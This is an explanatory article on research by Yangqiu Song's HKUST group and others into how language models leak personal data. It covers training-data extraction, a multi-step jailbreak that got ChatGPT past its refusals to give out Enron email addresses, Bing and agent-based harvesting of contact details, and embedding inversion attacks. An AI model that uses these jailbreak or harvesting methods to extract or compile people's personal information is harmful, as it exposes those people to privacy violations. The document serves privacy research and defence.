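# Yangqiu Song's research on how language models leak private information

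## Who Yangqiu Song is and how a language model can leak personal data

Yangqiu Song is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He received his PhD from Tsinghua University in January 2009, then worked at IBM Research China and, from 2010 to 2012, at Microsoft Research Asia. He went on to research posts in Hong Kong and at the University of Illinois, then became an assistant professor at West Virginia University, and he has been on the HKUST faculty since 2016. His web page listed him as an associate professor in September 2026. Most of his research is on knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the relations between them) and on getting machines to understand language. By number of papers, privacy is a fairly small part of his work. *Yangqiu Song*, his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists thirty conference entries for 2025, three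 of which have "privacy" in their titles.

The privacy papers are joint work, so the opinions in them are not Song's alone. Haoran Li began a doctorate under Song in 2020, finished it in January 2025 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Li's own web page lists him as first author of many of the group's privacy papers, often on equal terms with one or two others, with Song usually last.

Their subject is large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Some of the training text contains personal information, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name paired with a phone number.

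### Where personal data can escape

A language model can leak personal data from the text it was trained on, the text its users type in, and the sources it can search while it answers.

Training text comes largely from the web, where names, addresses and phone numbers are common. A model may retain particular passages or facts from this text and be able to reproduce them, which is called memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the model's weights store, from extraction, which concerns what the model outputs, since some memorised text is never output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the usual test, which takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if the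 model produces the other 50 exactly.

Cooper treats a match of fifty tokens, about 37 words, as the minimum for a claim of extraction, because a shorter match may be a common phrase or may come from the prompt. Personal details are nearly always shorter than that. A person or a model can often guess an email address from someone's name and employer, so one correct address is weaker evidence of memorisation than a page reproduced word for word. Whether the model memorised or guessed the address makes little difference to its owner.

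Providers keep logs of what users type, so that text is at risk even if the model never repeats it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed providers' policies and found that Anthropic had just extended its retention of consumer chats from 30 days to five years for anyone who did not opt out. They also list a leak of more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, through public links, which required no attack on the model. People and models can also infer private information from innocent remarks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment on a dataset of Reddit posts in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes correctly on its first guess 84% of the time.

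Searchable sources include the open web, a mailbox or a company database. The danger is mostly the aggregation of facts that were already available somewhere but used to take effort to find. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

### Attacks, sorted by what the attacker can reach

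The group surveyed more than 200 papers in *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The survey sorts attacks by what the attacker has access to, on the principle that more access should yield more private data. Li and colleagues first posted it on 16 October 2023 and revised it on 30 September 2024, so its statements about the state of the art describe the field as of the revision. Song is the last of the revision's twelve authors.

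Several of the attacks involve embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers with which a model represents a text, and software uses it for search and comparison. The main categories are these:

| What the attacker can reach | Attack | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| The training data or training process | Backdoor | A hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave |
| Only the model's prompts and replies | Training data extraction | Text the model has memorised |
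| Material that ends up in someone's prompt, such as a web page | Prompt injection | Control over what the model does next |
| The model's confidence in a given text, plus candidate records | Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data |
| Embeddings, plus similar texts for practice | Attribute inference | A private fact about the writer, such as a job or a hobby |
| Embeddings, plus similar texts for practice | Embedding inversion | The text itself, or some of its words |
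| Gradients (the adjustments a model computes from its training examples), plus similar texts | Gradient leakage | The text behind the adjustment |

Training data extraction requires the least from the attacker, who only has to chat with the model, so Li and colleagues call it the most practical of the attacks. In early work on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, researchers entered the exact words that came before someone's details in the training text and let the model continue. Later chatbots were trained to refuse such requests, so attackers turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Jailbreaks also worked without the original wording. The group's own study of ChatGPT used jailbreaks.

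Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to comparable text it wasn't. Phone numbers and identity numbers have fixed formats, so an attacker can generate candidates and check which ones the model gives unusually high probability. The same check helps with extraction, because a phone number that the model generates with high probability is more likely to come from the training data than to be made up.

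In attribute inference, the attacker collects texts whose writers' jobs or hobbies are known, computes the embeddings, and trains a small classifier to predict the job or hobby from the embedding. The attacker then applies the classifier to embeddings of strangers' texts. Embedding inversion replaces the classifier with a program that outputs words. Older versions returned an unordered set of words, while newer ones, including the group's, produce a whole sentence. Li and colleagues consider inversion the worse threat because the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what counts as sensitive and can read the private facts directly in the recovered sentence.

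They also doubt how much of this matters in practice. Both embedding attacks need practice texts that resemble the victim's, which a real attacker may not have. Both also need access to embeddings, which limits them to settings such as vector databases (stores of embeddings that search tools use). Li and Song had already published attacks of both kinds, so the criticism applies to their own work.

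Chen and colleagues instead divide the field into "privacy leakage" and "privacy attacks". These categories are hard to separate because, by their definition, attackers exploit leakage too. Sorting by access at least helps a defender decide what to restrict.

### Differential privacy

The defence with the firmest theory behind it is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in at most one record. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and O any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every O,

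Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here ε caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the cap. The factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 when ε = 2. Even ε = 2 gives strong protection. If a model trained without a certain letter has a one-in-a-trillion chance of reproducing it, adding the letter to the training data can raise that chance to at most about seven in a trillion, plus δ.

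Most researchers achieve this by changing the training step. For each example, the procedure computes the gradient, scales it down if it exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise before updating the model. The noise hides the individual record but also makes everything else harder for the model to learn.

Li and colleagues had two complaints about the results as of 2024. First, the guarantee covers a worst case in which the attacker can manipulate all the training data, so researchers can learn little from it about what a realistic attacker would get. Second, the method greatly reduced quality. Researchers had mostly tried it on fairly small models and simple tasks, and performance fell when the tasks became harder.

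Google has since tested the second complaint on a larger scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model whose entire initial training was differentially private, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its developers ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even counting near-copies, whereas every ordinary model in the same family showed some. But the model scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while an ordinary Gemma of the same size scored 39.75. The developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier. Private training from scratch is therefore feasible, but the quality gap that the survey described is still wide.

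Another limit is that VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single stretch of 1,024 tokens. If someone's phone number appears in twenty stretches, the guarantee for that number is much weaker.

### The other defences

Cryptography protects what users submit. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the whole input. Both can handle addition and multiplication but work poorly for other functions inside an LLM, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues found that researchers address this in two ways. Some replace these functions with simpler approximations, which can reduce accuracy and require retraining. Others keep the model unchanged and design faster protocols, with modest gains. Two years later, in *Privacy in Context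 Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) still judge these methods far too resource-intensive for LLMs.

Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw text. They exchange gradients instead, but gradient leakage attacks can reconstruct text from them. Adding noise to the gradients helps but, as before, lowers the model's quality.

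Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. In one result reported in the survey, it cut jailbreak success from 82.6% to 7.7% on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, but the researchers were deleting knowledge of how to do harm. That result doesn't show how well unlearning would delete one person's address. The remaining defences target particular attacks with output filters, extra training to refuse, and markers that separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. According to the survey, some of these are easy to bypass.

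In September 2024 the group judged the defences "not yet adequate". Ganesh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about the narrower problem of protecting prompts. They used the group's survey and three others to collect 31 papers on the problem, more than half of which had no discussion of their own limitations. They also give an example of why noise alone may not be enough. If a privacy tool replaced the name of a drug in a user's question with that of a similar drug, an eavesdropper would not learn the prescription but could still make a good guess at the illness.

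### What the survey recommended

Li and colleagues' technical advice includes studying prompt injection in real applications and combining the two cryptographic routes. They also want researchers to measure privacy by attacking protected models and reporting what leaks, instead of quoting ε and δ. The group had built a benchmark for this, PrivLM-Bench, and its results suggested that existing attacks fell far short of the powerful attacker that defenders had in mind. This is only partly reassuring, because a benchmark can test only known attacks.

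The other recommendations concern what should count as private. Commercial products typically scan for names, places and numbers and blank them out. A user who invents a character with a made-up address then gets a damaged story, and one who asks for a nearby restaurant gets no useful answer because the tool has removed the location. Blanking can also miss private information, because a chatbot may be able to infer personal facts from a long conversation even if no single message contains any. The group therefore calls for systems that judge a disclosure in its context, using social norms and privacy law, and its later work on contextual integrity pursues this approach. Few others were working on leaks of this kind. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that less than 8% dealt with inference of personal attributes, leaks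 through AI agents or the gathering of scattered facts.

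## Extracting email addresses and phone numbers from ChatGPT and Bing

In early 2023, most evidence that language models leak personal data came from GPT-2, which, unlike ChatGPT, had not been trained to refuse requests for such data. Microsoft had just connected a version of ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could still extract people's contact details from either product. They posted the paper in April 2023 and published it that December in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Song is the last of the paper's seven authors.

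The attacker in the study could only type text and read the replies, like any customer. This made the test realistic, but it also meant the researchers couldn't check what ChatGPT had been trained on. They had to pick personal data that was probably in the training text, which they took from two sources.

One source was the Enron email dataset, about half a million messages from some 150 employees of an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Several popular websites host copies. The researchers took from it 88 common addresses, all ending in @enron.com, 100 infrequent addresses from other domains, and 300 phone numbers. The other source was the web pages of computer science departments around the world, where they collected 50 staff email addresses and 50 phone numbers.

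A script searched each reply for anything formatted as an email address or phone number and compared it with the true one. The researchers also generated five replies per person and recorded whether any was right. For phone numbers, they counted partial matches of at least six digits in a row.

### What ChatGPT gave out

ChatGPT refused nearly all direct questions, but a multi-turn jailbreak got past most of the refusals. The table gives the number of addresses recovered.

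| Request | Common Enron addresses (88) | Infrequent addresses (100) | University staff addresses (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simpler jailbreak | 26 (30%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Multi-step jailbreak | 37 (42%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Multi-step jailbreak, most common of five answers | 52 (59%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |

These figures are for the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the Bing results below date from March to May of that year. Both systems are now retired, so the rates are not estimates for any current chatbot.

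The zero for direct questions is a little misleading, because ChatGPT gave the right address at least once in five attempts for 7 of the 88 common Enron names. The paper's claim that earlier attacks extracted nothing is therefore slightly too strong. With the multi-step jailbreak, ChatGPT gave the right address at least once in five attempts for 70 of the 88. An attacker wouldn't know which of the five answers was right, so the researchers tried taking the most common one.

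The multi-step jailbreak made ChatGPT much more willing to answer but often no more accurate. For university staff, the simpler jailbreak produced 10 addresses and the multi-step one produced 48, but only 2 were right in each case. For the infrequent addresses, the multi-step jailbreak produced 97 answers, all wrong.

ChatGPT did not give any phone number fully correctly. It offered a number for 101 of the 300 people in the Enron set and 20 of the 50 university staff. A few had six digits right, usually the area code and the exchange code after it, which leaves 10,000 possibilities for the last four digits.

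The same jailbreak did worse on three small open models. The best of them, Llama-2-7b-chat, gave 8 of the 88 common Enron addresses.

### Memorised or guessed

Li and colleagues reported that ChatGPT memorises certain personal information. A correct email address is poor evidence of memorisation. Suppose an attacker asks for the address of Marta Quill, an invented employee of a firm whose addresses end in company.com. Her name is not in the model's training data, but many business addresses in the form firstname.lastname@company.com are, so the model outputs marta.quill@company.com. The question already contained everything except the dot between her names and the @ sign. If the firm uses that format, the address is correct and the script counts it as a successful extraction.

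The zero for infrequent addresses fits this explanation, because those people had addresses outside Enron and the model had no single company format to apply. But it fits memorisation equally well, because models tend to retain text they have seen many times. The two groups of addresses differed in both frequency and domain, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Rare addresses at enron.com would have made a better control.

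In their section on limitations, Song and co-authors concede that most of the common Enron addresses follow a rule, and that success on them "does not necessarily imply that LLMs memorize these sensitive records". Elsewhere they treat the gain from majority voting as a sign of memorisation. This is unconvincing, because a model that applies the company's usual address format will also give the same answer most of the time.

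Their better evidence is an email that ChatGPT reproduced word for word. They asked it for the contents of 50 Enron messages, identifying each by details such as its sender, recipient, date and subject. The email it reproduced is about 140 words long and discusses whether to combine business meetings with a company trip. Nobody could guess that text, and it is nearly four times the length that Cooper treats as the minimum for a claim of extraction. ChatGPT also reproduced two shorter messages almost exactly, but one included a meeting time that wasn't in the original.

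So ChatGPT had very probably trained on at least some of the Enron emails and had memorised at least one. This makes it more plausible that it had also memorised addresses, but it doesn't show that it had memorised any particular one of the 52. The long email was also an exception. On average, the replies contained about 12% of the words in the original message, and the authors concluded that ChatGPT defended well against this kind of request.

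Seven months after the first version of the paper, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported much stronger evidence of memorisation in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found a prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo drop its chatbot style and emit stretches of its training text. They supplied no names for the model to build on, and they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, looked up each apparent item in the same collection, and found that 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised personal information.

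That attack is also obsolete now. It was specific to one model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to address it before publishing.

A follow-up test by Nasr and colleagues is relevant to the zeros in the table. They gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them, although it had produced all of them under the other prompt. A model may therefore have memorised an address even if it fails to give it when asked, so counting correct answers can understate memorisation. It can also overstate memorisation, because some correct answers are guesses.

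Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to remove the guesses. For each address or phone number s and prompt p they computed an overlap score

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

where LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that the two share and |s| is the length of the address or number. (They adjusted the calculation for the formats of emails and phone numbers.) A score near 1 means that the prompt practically contains the answer. They then tested three models whose training text is public, in 32 languages, by supplying the 100 tokens that came before each item in that text.

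The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested. The average overlap was 0.90 for these successes and 0.50 for the failures. When the researchers kept only cases with overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated leakage.

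That is probably too sweeping for the Enron case. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J, an older open model whose training text includes the Enron emails. Prompted 5,000 times with only an empty email header, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses that occur in those emails. The prompts contained no names from which it could have guessed them. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and Enron staff addresses recur in many message headers, whereas an ordinary person's address may appear on a single web page. The two results are compatible if models memorise the addresses that recur constantly in their training text and few others. In that case, some of the 52 addresses were memorised and some were guessed, in proportions that can't be determined from the 2023 data.

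Whether a model recites an email address or guesses it matters mostly for choosing a defence. Deleting an address from the training data stops a model from reciting it but not from guessing it. Some assessors already treat a guessed address as a privacy failure. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a proposal for monitoring chatbots' legal compliance, includes an invented case in which a chatbot infers a manager's email address from her company's usual format and receives the lowest possible score for privacy.

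### Bing and the cost of looking people up

Li and colleagues extracted contact details from Bing without a jailbreak, by giving it a person's name and institution and asking for the details. Bing returned the correct email address for 47 of the 50 university staff and the correct phone number for 24. ChatGPT had returned 2 correct email addresses and no correct phone numbers for the same people.

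Bing's chatbot found personal information mainly by searching the web rather than by recalling memorised data. The pages it cited closely resembled those from an ordinary Bing search, and it did well when a search could find the right page. For the Enron names, it recovered 17 of 20 common email addresses and 3 of 20 infrequent ones.

An attacker could obtain email addresses without knowing anyone's name. When the researchers gave only an organisation or email domain and asked for examples, 14 of 21 university addresses were correct, as were all 21 at Enron and 3 of 10 at other domains. The longer the list they requested, the more repetitions and errors it contained.

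Anyone could already find one professor's public email address in a minute, but in 2023 chatbots made it easier to collect thousands. Web pages are laid out differently, so a harvesting program typically needs adapting to each site. Some people also disguise their addresses to defeat such programs. One professor in the study had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign, and the chatbot found the address and converted it to the normal form on request. The group later took up the question of whether using public facts in a new setting violates privacy.

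The defences differ too. Unlearning and differential privacy act on what a model has learned in training, so they can't stop it from reading a web page. The remaining defences are to have the chatbot refuse requests and to change the web pages.

Li and colleagues typed their Bing queries by hand, which showed that each lookup was easy but not that the method worked at scale. Kim and colleagues (2025), at KAIST in South Korea, automated the process in *When LLMs Go Online*. They built agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, and let them search the web and follow links. Given only the names of ten leading universities, the agent using GPT-4o identified 570 computer science professors, then found email addresses for 95.9% of them and phone numbers for 71.4%. Each task took about ten seconds and cost around two cents, so one query for every professor would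 cost about $11.

The phone figure isn't comparable with Bing's 48%, though it is much higher, because Kim and colleagues studied different people and counted a success if any of five answers was right. They used models from July 2024. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on email addresses, while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to collect any personal information.

Such systems can gather much more than contact details. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 researchers who agreed to be profiled and gave several models each person's name and main affiliation. GPT-4o produced no correct facts without web search, but 71% of the facts it produced with search were correct. Their agent, which used GPT-4o to search repeatedly and combine the results, found about 70 facts per person in five minutes, and 92% of them were correct. Human experts took 18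 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. Academics publish an unusual amount about themselves, so these results are close to a worst case.

Models also refused less often when they could search. Qwen3 Coder, an Alibaba model, refused 97% of the requests without search and none with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its own Deep Research mode, but only about 3% when the study's agent used it. A refusal rate measured on one product is therefore weak evidence about the underlying model. All of the models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, so their refusal rates may not apply to newer models.

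The 2023 paper warned that a chatbot with search might link anonymous records to named people, citing New York taxi data that had exposed celebrities' homes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can now do something similar with online accounts. The researchers couldn't tell how much the models relied on memorised posts from sites such as Reddit, because developers rarely disclose their training data. They argue that any such memorisation makes little difference to the threat, since many social media platforms are in the training data.

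Agents may also collect personal data that their tasks don't require. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested did this, at rates from about 7% to 52%, and that those completing more tasks tended to collect more of this data.

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots in use in 2026 reveal phone numbers is anecdotal. In May, the journalist Matt Novak asked five of them for his own number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a number he had used for many years and a former home address, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had made in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give the number. This was one man's informal test, but it suggests that companies still differ in what personal information they let their chatbots disclose.

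Wrong answers can also do harm. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who had received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months because the two chatbots gave out his personal number as the contact for pharmacies and shops. The 2023 study would have scored those answers as failed attacks, as it did the 101 wrong numbers ChatGPT gave in the Enron test.

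## Recovering what people wrote from embeddings

The ChatGPT study concerned text in a model's training data. Song's group has also studied the text that people later submit to a service, which may leak even if the service receives only embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text. Embeddings are useful for search only because they preserve much of a text's meaning, and anyone who can use the same embedding model can train a second model to turn the numbers back into words. A law firm that sends a search provider only embeddings of its queries could therefore still reveal the queries, and a company that deletes its documents but keeps the embeddings could still leak what the documents said.

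### Predicting a speaker's persona

The group began with attribute inference, the prediction of a private fact from an embedding. In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) trained a GPT-2 chatbot on PersonaChat, a public set of about 11,000 conversations in which participants played assigned personas. The personas consist of short statements such as "I am a vegan", and the data contain 4,332 different statements.

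The chatbot turns each message into an internal list of numbers, which can serve as an embedding of the message. The researchers trained a small classifier to pick the speaker's persona statement from these numbers. It was right 37.59% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always guessing the most common statement. The labelled messages were ones that expressed the persona. For example, one speaker wrote "Cool, I am a vegan", and the classifier picked "I am a vegan". The experiment therefore shows that the numbers can reveal what a message says, but not that they reveal anything beyond it.

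Li and colleagues then tried to remove the leak through training. Because a defender doesn't know which classifier an attacker will use, they trained a stand-in attacker alongside the chatbot and added two objectives to the usual one of predicting the next word.

One objective uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose there are C persona statements, and the stand-in gives statement k the probability Pr(k | f(u)) after seeing f(u), the embedding of message u. The divergence from an even spread is

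D = −(1/C) · Σₖ log(C · Pr(k | f(u)))

This is zero when the stand-in considers every statement equally likely, so reducing it pushes the stand-in towards a blind guess. (The simplified loss printed in the paper drops the logarithm. That would make it a constant, since the probabilities sum to 1, so the code probably computes something else.)

The other objective reduces mutual information, which is how much an observer can learn about the persona from the embedding. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Li and colleagues approximated it by training the stand-in to predict the persona and the chatbot to make those predictions fail. They then froze the chatbot and trained a new attacker against it.

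| Training | Attack accuracy | Guesses on one persona | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.59% | 1.34% | 14.8 |
| KL objective only | 14.43% | 10.60% | 28.9 |
| Mutual information only | 0.53% | 99.84% | 18.7 |
| Both | 0.53% | 81.87% | 19.7 |

With both objectives, the attacker did worse than always guessing the most common persona. It mostly answered "My favorite color is blue", whatever the message. The chatbot's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, rose by a third (lower is better). Its replies stayed about as close in meaning to the human ones, with a similarity score of 0.850, compared with 0.851 before. Li and colleagues concluded that the defence had almost no effect on quality, though they relied on automatic measures.

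The protection was weaker when the attacker tried to infer only a broad topic. The researchers grouped the personas into eight topics, such as jobs, pets and family, and withheld three of them from the defender. Attack accuracy fell from 72% to 30%, still above the 23% achieved by always guessing the most common topic. Learning that someone is talking about pets is not a serious breach, but the defence did leave some information in the embedding. The real attacker also had the same design as the stand-in, so a more capable one might have recovered more.

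### Rebuilding the whole sentence

Embedding inversion doesn't need a prepared list of personas, but the attacks available in 2020 recovered words without their order. As Li, Xu and Song (2023) explain in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, an attacker who recovers "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" can't tell who likes whom. In practice, the older attacks recovered even less, mostly words such as "the" and "to".

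Their alternative is the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA). The attacker collects sentences similar to the victim's, gets the embedding of each from the victim's embedding model, and trains a decoder, a model that writes text one word at a time. The decoder was a GPT-2 with random initial weights. It receives the embedding in the position where the first token would normally go, after an extra layer has adjusted the embedding's length if necessary. For a sentence x made up of the words w₀ to w₍ᵤ₋₁₎, the training loss is

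L(x) = −Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from 0 to u − 1 and f(x) is the embedding. This is the ordinary next-word loss with f(x) added to the context. A term is large when the decoder gave a low probability to the word that actually came next, so the decoder learns to use whatever in f(x) helps it predict. To attack, it takes a stranger's embedding, writes a first word, and continues until it produces an end marker. Training took about seven hours on two graphics cards.

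Li and colleagues attacked five embedding models (Sentence-RoBERTa, two versions of SimCSE, Sentence-T5 and MPNet) on two datasets, PersonaChat and a set of questions and sentences from Wikipedia. Two years later, Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues repeated the work at the University of Amsterdam in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025). The table gives the range across the five models. F1 combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of original words recovered. Named entities are names of people, places and similar things.

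| Measure | PersonaChat, 2023 | PersonaChat, 2025 | Wikipedia, 2023 | Wikipedia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, GEIA | 53–63% | 53–63% | 34–37% | 32–36% |
| F1, better older attack | 36–41% | 50–57% | 30–34% | 35–39% |
| Named entities, GEIA | 28–56% | 26–51% | 15–18% | 12–17% |
| Named entities, older attacks | under 1% | under 2% | under 3% | under 3% |

The replication reproduced GEIA's scores, but the older attack did much better than it had in the original paper. GEIA's lead in F1 on PersonaChat shrank from 13–24 points to 3–9, and on Wikipedia the older attack was slightly ahead. Tragoudaras and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, though they found that the settings for the older attacks in the released code differed from those in the paper. The original claim that GEIA has better F1 is therefore doubtful. GEIA kept its large advantage in recovering names, which matters more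 for privacy because an attack can score well on F1 by getting common words right.

Small talk is predictable, so some of the recovered words could have been guesses. Li and colleagues checked this with a GPT-2 model given the conversation so far and the first word of the hidden sentence, but no embedding. It recovered 23% of the original words, compared with 60–72% for GEIA, so most of GEIA's success came from the embedding. GEIA also reproduced 13–19% of the PersonaChat sentences exactly, apart from punctuation.

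On Wikipedia, fewer than 1% of GEIA's reconstructions were exact. Given the embedding of "What was Fresno's population in 2010?", GEIA got the year right in nine of ten attempts but missed the city in seven, naming Tucson, Mexico City or Florida in some of them. It also sometimes replaced the cello in "I love playing the cello!" with a violin or a clarinet. The attacker learns the subject of the sentence but can't tell whether a particular name in it is correct. That may be enough to reveal that someone asked about a disease, but GEIA as tested was unreliable for recovering a secret such as a client's name.

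The test setup also favoured the attacker, because Li and colleagues trained the decoder on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. In a further experiment on SST-2, a sentiment analysis dataset of about 70,000 sentences, GEIA recovered under 1% of named entities and did worse than an older attack. The researchers attributed this to the small amount of training data.

Tragoudaras and colleagues tested whether embeddings also leak the embedding model's own training text. They took Wikipedia sentences from that text, masked the names, and embedded what was left. They then compared the probabilities that GEIA's decoder assigned to the true names and to plausible substitutes. The true names were clearly more probable when the decoder had the embedding, but there was almost no difference without it. They took this as evidence of leakage from training. However, they didn't run the same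 test on sentences that the embedding models hadn't trained on, and a masked sentence can still contain clues to the name, such as Erwin Rommel's date of birth in one of theirs.

### Attacks on commercial embeddings

Later in 2023, another group published vec2text, which adds a correction step. It embeds its first guess, compares the result with the target embedding, revises the guess, and repeats the process several times. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

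In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to embedding models that OpenAI and Mistral sell. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, apart from capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. It recovered 24.5% of general prompts, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The figures for Mistral's model were lower, at 31.6% for health prompts and 18.5% for general ones.

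These results weaken the objection that an attacker needs training texts similar to the victim's, because Elaasar and Lopes trained on 8.8 million web passages and tested on different sources. Training for the OpenAI model also took only about 61 hours on five graphics cards. But the health prompts were not patient records, and many may have followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which are easy to complete. Unlike Li and colleagues, the researchers ran no test without the embedding, so it is unknown what share of the correct results were lucky guesses.

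*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, an attack that needs even less preparation because it requires no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. An LLM proposes candidate sentences, and the attack selects those that best match the target while learning to translate between its own embedding model and the victim's. The attacker must still be able to query the victim's model, which any paying customer can do if the model is commercial.

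In split learning, a related setting, a user's machine and a server each train part of a model and exchange intermediate values instead of text. Other researchers, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), showed in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* that a curious server can reconstruct the user's private text.

### Why private training doesn't protect users' text

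Developers sometimes call a model privacy-preserving because they trained it with differential privacy. Song's group tested what this protects in *PrivLM-Bench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark published at ACL 2024. They further trained publicly available models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, on standard language tasks, with and without differential privacy. The differentially private versions used ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which is a loose formal guarantee because it lets one record multiply the probability of a result by e⁸, or about 3,000.

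They then ran three attacks on each suitable model:

- For data extraction, they planted invented secrets in the training data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and repeated some more often than others. A secret counted as exposed if the model considered it more likely than every unplanted alternative of the same type.
- For membership inference, they measured how well an attacker could tell training records from other records.
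- For embedding inversion, they used GEIA on text that users might submit to the finished model.

The table shows two of the models, each trained by updating all its weights. The first task has three possible answers and the second has two. The secrets test applies only to models that generate text, so RoBERTa has no result.

| Model and task | Differential privacy | Task accuracy | Secrets exposed | Membership inference (50% is guessing) | Inversion F1 |
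|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MNLI | No | 82.9% | 100% | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, MNLI | Yes | 47.7% | 48.8% | 51.7% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, QNLI | No | 93.4% | – | 61.1% | 20.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, QNLI | Yes | 84.3% | – | 50.2% | 22.1% |

Differential privacy reduced membership inference to roughly the level of guessing. It also halved the number of exposed secrets in GPT-2 XL, although secrets repeated often in the training data remained at risk. Some of this protection may be due to how little the private GPT-2 learned, since guessing would give it about 33% accuracy. RoBERTa is better evidence, because it lost only nine points of accuracy and membership inference still failed.

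Inversion worked about as well on the private models as on the ordinary ones, and F1 scores across the benchmark usually differed by less than two points in either direction. Li and colleagues argue that this follows from the definition of differential privacy, which concerns only training records. If a hospital trains a model privately on old patient records, the guarantee covers those records. The noise added in training does not hide a new patient's question. The benchmark therefore shows that the label "private" is misleading more than it shows a flaw in the method. *Robust Privacy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for classifiers, between reducing what a model memorises and limiting what leaks when people use it.

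### Protecting the embeddings themselves

A defender can instead add noise to each embedding before releasing it. The noise has to be slight because larger changes make the search results worse, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026). Slight noise seemed to be enough against vec2text. The attack embeds its guesses through the same noisy service, so both the guess and the target contain noise when it compares them, and its corrections go wrong.

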